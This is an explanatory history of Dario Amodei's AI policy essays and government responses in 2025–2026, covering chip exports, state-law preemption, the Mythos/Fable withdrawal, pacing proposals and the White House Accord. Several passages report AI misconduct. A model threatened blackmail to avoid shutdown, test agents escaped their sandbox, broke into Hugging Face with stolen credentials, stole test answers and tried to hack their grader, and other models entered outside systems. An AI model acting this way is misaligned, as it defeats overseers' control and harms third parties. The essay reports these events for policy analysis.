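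*The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) asks what a national security adviser should fear if 50 million such geniuses appeared around 2027. Amodei gave five answers:

- The AI might pursue goals of its own.
- It might help a disturbed person make a biological weapon.
- A government or company might use it to seize power.
- It might put huge numbers of people out of work and make a few people extremely rich.
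- Very fast scientific progress might have side effects that nobody foresaw.

Amodei thought good management could probably overcome all of these. He wanted laws that made labs disclose their safety practices, and stricter rules later if the evidence of danger grew. He called stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would continue developing it, but by September he was calling for a slowdown.

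In June 2026 Amodei decided that the evidence had grown enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that he had waited because a detailed law might have enforced the wrong precautions, which is much the same reason Anthropic gave in its 2024 letter on SB 1047. The company had repeatedly had this problem with its own voluntary safety policy. He changed his mind largely because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model released to selected companies in April, which could find unknown security flaws in software and combine them into working attacks.

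He now wanted government to treat frontier models roughly as it treats aircraft. An outside assessor would test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed, or reverse its release. Anthropic published a draft law alongside the essay and promised substantial money to promote it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* said the ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

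Some reviewers praised the essays. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) called the January essay a must-read, more for its remedies than its warnings. In *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, Frazier (2026) called it thorough and thought that evaluating its recommendations could help state and federal regulators.

Sacks, Trump's adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had said that June that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI. Others, who are more worried about AI than Amodei, object that he caricatures them as quasi-religious and that he dismissed a slowdown in a few paragraphs. They also point out that many of the January essay's defences depend on a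 company watching how people use its model, which is impossible once anyone can download the model and run it privately.

### Chips for China

Amodei's position on chip exports hardly changed between 2024 and 2026. He defended it at greatest length in a January 2025 essay, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had reportedly cost much less than its American rivals. Many people concluded that American export controls had failed. Amodei told ChinaTalk he wrote the essay because people who hadn't followed the technology closely were getting things wrong.

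In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was already falling about fourfold a year. He judged DeepSeek's underlying model, V3, to be perhaps a factor of two behind the best American models, so it would have been normal for V3 to cost about an eighth as much as American models developed a year earlier. He also argued that cheaper training doesn't reduce the demand for chips, because companies spend the savings on training smarter models.

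He then argued that AI smarter than almost everyone at almost everything would need millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many chips, both it and the United States would have such AI, and China might put more of it to military use. If it couldn't, the United States and its allies might gain a lasting lead. Smugglers could supply tens of thousands of chips, but would struggle to hide $100 billion of trade. He wanted the government to close loopholes and ban the H20, a chip Nvidia could still sell to China.

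Huang and others reply that export controls give Chinese chipmakers a protected home market and a strong reason to catch up. Both sides may be right, since controls could slow China for several years and strengthen its industry after that. The slowdown matters far more if powerful AI arrives by 2027, but Huang's argument looks better if it takes until 2040.

The table sets the main US decisions beside Amodei's position and Huang's known contacts with Trump.

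| Date | US decision | Amodei's position | Huang's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence to sell the H20 to China, in effect a ban | What he had asked for in January | Days earlier, he attended a dinner at Trump's Florida home |
| May 2025 | Commerce drops Biden's rule limiting chip exports worldwide | Anthropic had supported the rule, with changes | He was in Saudi Arabia during Trump's visit that week |
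| July and August 2025 | H20 sales may resume, with 15% of the revenue going to the government | Opposed | He met Trump at the White House shortly before the July decision |
| December 2025 | Trump says Nvidia may sell China the much stronger H200, for a 25% cut | Opposed | He met Trump the week before |
| January 2026 | A Commerce rule allows H200 licences case by case, with conditions | Opposed | The rule put the December decision into effect |

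Only the first decision, on the H20, matched Amodei's position, and it would probably have been the same without him. The Republican chair and the senior Democrat of the House committee on competition with China asked for limits on the H20 the same week he published his essay, and officials were reportedly already discussing them. According to Phenomenal World (2025), no major technology company dared to suggest in March 2025 that China should get leading American AI hardware.

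Huang's access is a better explanation for the later decisions. Trump said he negotiated the August deal with Huang, asking for 20% of the revenue and settling for 15%. Nothing similar connects Amodei with any decision on chips. But the dinner in April didn't prevent restrictions on the H20, so access wasn't always enough. The administration was also negotiating with China over rare earths, the metals that American manufacturers need for magnets, and officials described the H20 as part of those talks. Other officials, including Sacks, already wanted what Huang was asking for, because they believed that China would stay dependent on American technology if it could buy some of it.

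At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, a week after the H200 rule, Amodei compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, as Analytics India Magazine (2026) reported. The comparison drew wide attention but didn't reverse the rule. In his June essay he still asked for tighter controls, and backed two pending bills, MATCH and OVERWATCH, as a good first step. Enforcement had also slackened, and S&P Global (2026) reported in July that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau had not added anyone to its blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008.

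### The ten-year ban on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's tax and spending bill, which included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Amodei argued against the ban in *The New York Times* on 5 June. He called ten years far too long for a technology that might change the world within two, and described an experiment in which an Anthropic model threatened to expose a user's affair to avoid being shut down. He wrote that without a federal plan, a ban would mean "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop".

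Amodei proposed a national standard that would require frontier developers to publish how they test their models and what they do about serious risks. Once in place, it could override state laws so that companies had one set of rules.

On 1 July, the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, did most to bring this about. Her state had passed a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices, and she also cared about children's safety online. Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter in the Senate, had tied it to federal broadband money. At the end of June, he and Blackburn agreed on a five-year version with exceptions for voice imitation and children's online safety. About a day later, after children's safety groups and allies of Steve Bannon attacked the deal, she abandoned it and put forward the amendment that removed the ban, working with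 Maria Cantwell, a Democrat.

Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, also asked Congress to drop the ban. Forty attorneys general from both parties had opposed it in mid-May. Senator Josh Hawley was against it as well.

The order of events suggests that the article was not a main cause. Blackburn had said at a hearing on 21 May, two weeks before the article appeared, that Congress couldn't stop the states from acting until it had passed its own protections. The attorneys general had written even earlier. No senator is known to have cited Amodei as a reason for their vote. The article may have helped a little by making it harder to claim that the whole industry needed the ban, which several of the biggest technology companies were lobbying for. Anthropic was also lobbying against the ban, so a senator who repeated Amodei's arguments might have heard them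 in a meeting rather than read them in the article.

The 99–1 vote exaggerates how many senators agreed with Amodei. Once the compromise collapsed, the ban was going to lose, and even Cruz voted to remove it, leaving Thom Tillis as the only senator who voted to keep it. Many of the 99 still liked the idea of a single national rule, and the idea soon came back. Trump signed his order against state AI laws that December. According to Pillsbury (2026), by June 2026 the Justice Department had joined a lawsuit by Musk's xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, and members of both parties were circulating a draft that would create federal AI rules and temporarily override some state ones. Amodei had suggested roughly this exchange of a national standard for limits on the states, but many other companies had wanted a national standard too.

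### The June 2026 order and the withdrawal of two models

Washington's interest in dangerous models grew quickly after Anthropic's Mythos model appeared in April. Officials talked publicly about an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, some weeks before Amodei's June essay compared AI regulation to aviation, so the similar analogy doesn't show that they got the idea from the essay. They were reacting to Mythos, which probably did more to change their minds than anything Amodei had written.

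Events then moved very fast:

- 2 June: Trump signed Executive Order 14409.
- 9 June: Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards against use in cyberattacks.
- 10 June: Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential*.
- 11 June: Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a way around the safeguards.
- 12 June: The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. Anthropic took both offline that night.
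- 26 June: The government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions (Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026)).
- 30 June: Commerce lifted the restrictions, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The White House's executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), was much weaker than what Amodei wanted. It opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation" that would stifle innovation, and it tells agencies to set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers can show the government their most powerful models before release. Tech Policy Press found that the period of early access had shrunk from 90 days in a May draft to 30 in the final order. Both versions ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Amodei thanked the administration for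 this incremental step and asked it to go further.

Ten days after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) described applying export controls to AI models and access to them as unprecedented. The letter covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

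### The government's reasons

Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials also told Anthropic about a "jailbreak", a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards. Sacks wrote that the government had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had acted reluctantly when he refused (Fortune (2026)).

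Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said the technique had found a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan report in *The week that changed AI* (2026) that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which many specialists say no company knows how to build.

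The government's accounts of what prompted the letter are hard to reconcile. On the day of the order, an official told Axios that another company's claim to have jailbroken Mythos had led to the decision (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government had made its own assessment. The earlier account probably deserves more weight, because it came before officials had to defend the decision to Congress.

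Earlier concerns also played a part. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* describes concern that a China-linked organisation had obtained Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a government-approved list of 111. One was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of Chinese ties. Some reports named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for considering it linked to China.

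Some observers suspected the government of retaliating against Anthropic for refusing, earlier in 2026, to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The administration had already told federal agencies to stop using the models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that nobody had explained why the government singled out Anthropic. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. OpenAI staggered a release later that month, also at the government's request, which suggests that the security concern was at least partly real.

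### Why this was not the power he had asked for

| | Amodei's proposal | The June letter |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A new statute | The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 |
| Models covered | All those above a computing threshold | Two models from one company |
| Evidence | Tests by a qualified outside assessor | A reported jailbreak and an unpublished government assessment |
| Danger | Four named risks | Use by foreign military intelligence |
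| Protection against favouritism | Required by law | None visible, and no review by other departments |

The same evening, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but said this action did not follow such a process. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* similarly called the result the worst version of a licensing system. The legal basis was also doubtful, because customers use these models over the internet and export-control experts told Reuters that the regulations don't cover remote access.

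The letter's timing, two days after the essay, appears to be a coincidence. Amazon's tests of a model released on 9 June prompted the decision, and the security agencies were already worried. The letter also contained nothing distinctive from Amodei's proposal. Officials would almost certainly have sent it even if he had published nothing that week.

Anthropic's public warnings about Mythos are a more plausible influence. The company had said for two months that the model was too dangerous for general release. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus as saying, "They wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand." The criticism is partly fair, since officials who had heard such warnings had reason to take a jailbreak seriously. But officials also had access to Mythos, and government testers had examined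 Fable 5 before its release, so they didn't need to rely on Anthropic's description.

Kahn also reports that Dean Ball, then outside government, called the order "cartoonish" because the same administration favoured selling advanced chips to China. This was the worst combination for Amodei, because the government was willing to sell China the hardware he wanted it to withhold while it stopped British and other customers from using his models.

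Commerce lifted the restrictions after Anthropic promised, among other things, to actively look for and address security risks, according to DW. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argued that such volatility undercut AI governance worldwide at a pivotal time. But the episode left the government with a kind of blocking power. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's spread if they didn't follow the voluntary route.

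Critics on the left and right both described the result as licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in June that a supposedly voluntary programme had become involuntary licensing. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) made the same case after the administration reportedly finished the programme's details in August and declined to publish them. Amodei had asked for public rules that applied equally to every lab, and in November he asked Congress for them again.

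## The calls to slow AI in autumn 2026, and what governments did

In the second half of 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies, and then the heads of several of those companies, asked governments to help slow the development of AI. The White House, the Senate and Downing Street quickly took notice. By early December, the United States had a voluntary agreement on safety checks, and Britain had promised to seek an international one. Neither limits how fast a company may improve its models. A series of incidents in which AI systems broke into other people's computers probably influenced governments more than the essays did, and was also one of the reasons the executives wrote.

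### A break-in and a letter

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped onto the internet. Sanders later cited the incident in support of his bill to ban superintelligence. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), two models, one newly released and one an internal research system, found an unknown flaw that let them out of a sealed test environment. They then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and took the answers to the cybersecurity test they had been given. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing.

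Altman had generally favoured fast development, but the break-in shook him. He said it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, and told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). His podcast remark came six weeks before Amodei's essay on pacing.

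The letter *Pacing the Frontier* came out on 28 July. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, all employees of companies building frontier models. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and Zhao, who are among the 22 leading figures counted earlier, as well as Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever of the start-up Safe Superintelligence.

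The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". Pacing means slowing how fast the most capable models improve, without stopping development. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. They mainly feared that AI systems would begin designing their own successors faster than anyone could understand or control them.

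They were not yet asking any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". They wanted to be able to slow down later, with a neutral party checking that every company was doing the same.

In 2026, insiders at the leading labs asked for the means to verify a stop and left the decision on whether to stop for later. This was almost the reverse of the 2023 pause letter, which was signed mostly by people outside those labs and demanded an immediate stop that nobody could verify. The 2026 request was more practical, but it was also much easier to sign because it didn't oblige any company to do anything.

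OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it wrote that "at some point in the future" AI might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. The pause letter had challenged OpenAI over the same phrase in 2023. Mowshowitz defended preparing early, arguing that otherwise companies and governments would either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods.

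At least five of the six companies that signed an accord with Trump in September had been in talks with his officials before Amodei published anything about pacing. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others on 4 August to clear up confusion over how it would treat frontier models. The result was a voluntary arrangement for government review of new models.

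### Jacob Coxon resigns

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

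Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that Coxon had given up his shares to leave. This made it hard to accuse him of advertising, a suspicion that nearly every warning from a chief executive raises. He told Mills, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." Colleagues who had stayed at Anthropic also supported him. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

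Within a day Sanders said he agreed with Coxon and would soon introduce his bill. Coxon probably didn't give him the idea, because Sanders had been campaigning against unrestricted AI development since at least March. But a few social media posts by a little-known researcher got a senator's public support faster than most of the long essays in this history did. It helped that the posts appeared seven weeks after a real break-in. A year earlier, they might have got about as much notice as Sharma's letter did in February.

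### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, four days after Coxon's announcement, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for the whole industry to slow down. In January, Amodei had described a substantial slowdown as untenable. He now gave two reasons for wanting one, neither of which was Coxon's resignation.

The first reason was recursive self-improvement. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build the next generation of AI. If this continued unchecked, developers might no longer understand or control what they were building.

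The second was the OpenAI break-in. The agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the software that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei thought that more capable agents with equally bad goals could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that in six to 12 months a swarm of such agents might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He added that similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

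He also explained why he had changed his mind about slowing down. He wrote that in 2023 nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. The models of the day couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI was like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models sometimes cheat and deceive, so researchers can learn from them. He thought that even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

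His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Embedded evaluators. Each frontier lab gives a team of outside assessors ongoing access like that of employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help to assess both finished models and the process of training them. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately and called on governments to require it of other labs.
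- Democratic coordination. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Global coordination. The United States and its allies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify that they are being kept.

The first step supports the other two. A lab that has promised to slow down could secretly break its promise, and its rivals would expect it to. If evaluators work inside every lab, each company can know that the others are slowing down too. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

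The second step has a legal problem as well as a commercial one. Competitors that agree to hold back their products may be breaking antitrust law. Amodei acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Even if all the labs wanted to slow down, they might therefore be unable to agree to do so on their own.

The argument about timing is the essay's strongest. It answers an objection that the 2023 letter did not answer well, and researchers can test part of it by seeing whether work on current models produces better safety methods. The forecast of a botnet within a year is much weaker, because Amodei presents it as a worry and gives no calculation. If he is right about the dates, though, his own plan has very little time. Six to 12 months from September 2026 is March to September 2027, and Congress would struggle to pass a law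 by then, let alone democracies to reach an agreement with China.

Altman, Musk and Hassabis, who led three rival labs, responded favourably the same weekend. The proposal, made by the head of a fourth lab, would limit what all four labs did. The three leaders' support was conditional in practice, because the plan let each of them wait until the others were also bound.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition was making AI more dangerous, but asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. This is a good question, but it is a fairer objection to a voluntary agreement than to the essay, which asks governments to impose the first step on every lab.

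### Trump and the Senate respond

On Monday 14 September, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. He may have been referring to Amodei, Coxon or the newspapers in general, but he had publicly rejected the essay's premise within two days of its publication.

Senators were more receptive. On 15 September Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were pressing party leaders for a vote on their AI bill. Solender (2026) presented this as a rare moment of agreement in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Amodei did not prompt Hawley's interest in the subject, since Hawley had opposed the ban on state AI laws in 2025.

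On 14 September Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described another Senate draft, which would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The draft is unlikely to have been a response to the essay, because Senate staff could hardly have negotiated all this over a weekend. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, had also reported two days before the essay that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. Amodei's June proposal, which also included a power to block models, came early enough to have influenced the draft. So did the government's withdrawal of Anthropic's models that month, which gave senators an example of such a power being used without a law to govern it.

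Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress and a president still opposed to regulation. The next day, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that Congress had essentially lost its chance to act before the November elections.

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate for unanimous consent to advance his AI Emergency Button Act, which would create a "kill switch" for AI. This procedure skips the usual debate but fails if a single senator objects. The attempt failed in mid-September, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

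### The White House Accord

On 29 September, 17 days after the essay, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The signatories were Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of controls:

- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. This covers cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the company should make sure that its models don't hack into systems or enter them in unintended ways.
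- An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The Accord says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but it creates no new legal requirement. Trump told reporters that the Accord was "morally binding".

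| | Amodei's essay, 12 September | The Accord, 29 September |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | Evaluators inside each lab, with ongoing access like that of employees | An independent auditor or evaluator, with no set level of access |
| What the outsiders check | Safety promises, incidents, finished models and training methods | Whether the company's own controls work |
| Coordination among labs | Common standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Regular meetings on standards and good practice |
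| Limit on pace | Yes, through coordination | None |
| Enforcement | Governments require other labs to accept embedded evaluators | None, though a law may follow eventually |
| Other countries | Agreements with authoritarian governments where possible | None |

Outside evaluation is the only substantial part of Amodei's essay that reappears in the Accord, and the Accord's version is weaker. An auditor who visits once a year to confirm that a company follows its own procedures would probably satisfy it. That auditor might never see a training run in progress, though Amodei most wanted outsiders to be present during training.

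The idea in the Accord need not have come from him, either. Four of the six companies had already promised some outside testing in their 2023 commitments to the White House. The four layers also closely resemble the way listed American companies check their accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an independent audit committee of the board. A government lawyer could have drafted the Accord from that model without reading anything about AI. A provision for evaluators with employee-like access would have been much better evidence of copying, but the Accord did not include one.

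In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) later wrote that the Accord "advocated similar steps across the industry" to his first step. The Accord did support outside evaluation in general, but his description overstates how similar the details were. On the day of the Accord, he told reporters that it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership.

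Huang's signature also suggests that the text requires little, since he seldom agrees with Amodei about AI. Trump could sign it too, only 15 days after the "hoax" remark, because the companies were promising to police themselves, which required no concession from anyone who thought the danger was imaginary.

In September, while Trump was hosting a Chinese state visit, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. This came closer to Amodei's third step, and he applauded it in a footnote to his November essay. Diplomats usually prepare such agreements for months before a state visit, so an essay published the same month as the visit is unlikely to have been the source. The hotline also does not address how fast either country develops AI.

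### The incidents as a rival explanation

The break-ins probably explain the Accord better than the essay does. Mascellino points out that the clause about models that hack into other systems followed disclosures by three of the six signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models entered outside systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had reported incidents of their own. Basu likewise describes the Accord as Washington's response to "the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet". *The New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

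The effects of the essay and the incidents are hard to separate because the July break-in was one of Amodei's two reasons for writing. The break-in could also have prompted the Accord, so the fact that the Accord came after the essay does not show that the essay influenced officials. The August meeting at the White House, held after the break-in but before the essay, had already produced a voluntary arrangement with most of the same companies, so Trump would probably have signed something like the Accord that autumn even without the essay.

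The essay may have had smaller effects, such as on how quickly the companies joined the talks. Lab heads who had just publicly called for a slowdown would have found it awkward to refuse outside auditors two weeks later. But no official is known to have cited the essay as a reason for the Accord.

### A bill blocked on the same day

On Tuesday 29 September, the day Trump signed the Accord, Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. A Republican senator objected, and Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, identifies him as Ted Cruz, citing Warner's office. Some reports described this as the Senate blocking a bill for compulsory AI safety reviews. Kennedy's separate bill had failed in the same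 way two weeks earlier.

A single senator blocked the bill. The Senate never voted on it, so nobody knows how many members would have supported it. Warner promised to keep trying, but expected Congress to be away until after the elections.

The Accord is unlikely to have stopped the wider effort to write a law. On the morning of the signing, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were already stuck and that senators might not be able to introduce a bill before the election. At most, the Accord gave opponents of legislation a new argument, that the companies had the problem under control. This may have left supporters of enforceable rules worse off than if there had been no agreement.

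### "Please shut up"

The executives' warnings also annoyed people in Washington. In September, Basu called Amodei a "MAGA bogeyman". On 24 October, Axios described the reaction in an article titled *Washington's message to AI execs: Please shut up*. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, objected in a letter, and Anthropic had difficulty with the draft bill it was promoting.

Companies often offer legislators draft laws, and legislators often find them useful. But a draft from a company that the law would regulate can easily look like an attempt at regulatory capture, and Sacks made this accusation about Amodei's November proposals.

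The companies' finances made the warnings harder to take at face value. In the week of the Accord, Reuters reported on Anthropic's leaked prospectus for its share sale, which described a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion and included a warning to investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies have to disclose serious risks to investors, and the warning may be entirely sincere. Still, politicians could understandably be irritated to hear that a product might end the world when shares in it would soon be on sale.

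The reaction was a result of the attention the executives had attracted. Berg and his colleagues had faced a similar reaction in the 1970s, but they had asked a funder that could act without Congress. The AI executives needed Congress and the president, so they had more to lose by irritating politicians.

### 30 November

The lab heads continued to speak publicly. On 30 November Amodei published his second essay on pacing, Altman and Brockman published one of their own, and the British prime minister called for an international agreement.

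Amodei now addressed Congress directly. He thought that a good federal law should have at least five elements:

- compulsory risk assessments, some of which California's SB 53 already requires
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement
- pacing of the frontier as a whole

The plan would let the government block risky training. It would also make a company wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This was the most specific pacing proposal yet. Even if training a new model took no time, a company could take this step only about four to six times a year. But the waits would not limit the size of each improvement, and lawmakers would have to define "much stronger" so that companies couldn't avoid the wait by releasing many slightly stronger models.

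Amodei still considered a general pause infeasible and undesirable. He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that it is possible to build AI safely. He said Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

He had also moved away from his 2025 suggestion that a national standard could override state laws. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as now wanting a federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. He also thought people should still be able to sue a company that had obeyed the law but failed to take reasonable care. These positions probably lost him allies. The Senate draft from September had paired federal safety rules with an override of state laws, and many companies would accept the rules only to get the override.

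Mowshowitz agreed with Amodei about state laws and liability but not about Anthropic's overall strategy. Amodei calls that strategy a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic competes at the frontier and adopts good safety practices, putting pressure on other labs to copy them. He admits that staying ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects that this makes everyone race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. He considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate", which, if true, means a lab could follow all of Amodei's advice and still build something it couldn't control.

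Altman and Brockman titled their essay *People must remain in control of the future*. Mowshowitz headed his discussion of OpenAI's position "OpenAI Also Wants to Pace". That position had changed considerably since 2023, when Altman criticised the pause letter, and even since July, when OpenAI had put pacing off to an unspecified time.

In Britain, Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI could be near a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. According to the prime minister's office, Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. Hassabis, whose company is based in London, endorsed Burnham's call.

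The compact is closer to the Accord than to Amodei's five principles, since it covers independent checks but doesn't propose a speed limit. The G20 is a more promising setting for his third step, because both the United States and China are members. But the group works by consensus, so any member can weaken the text. Eleven days earlier, Trump had told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

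### The position in early December

The United States had no new federal law on frontier AI. The Democrats won control of Congress in November and take over in January 2027. They will then decide which bills reach the floor, and Cruz will no longer lead the committee that handles most technology bills in the Senate. But most bills still need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

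Trump's views were therefore still decisive, but they were unclear. After dismissing the danger as a hoax, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence in October. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. Two weeks later he again opposed robust regulation. These statements are compatible with another voluntary agreement and perhaps a narrow law, but not with letting officials limit how fast American labs develop AI.

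The texts were most effective at getting attention. Coxon's posts reached a very large audience, senators from both parties competed to have their bills heard, and the president took a public position within days. The incidents account for much of this attention, because a break-in at a real company is news whoever writes about it. But the warnings probably led politicians to treat the break-in as a sign of worse to come, when they might otherwise have seen it as an ordinary security failure.

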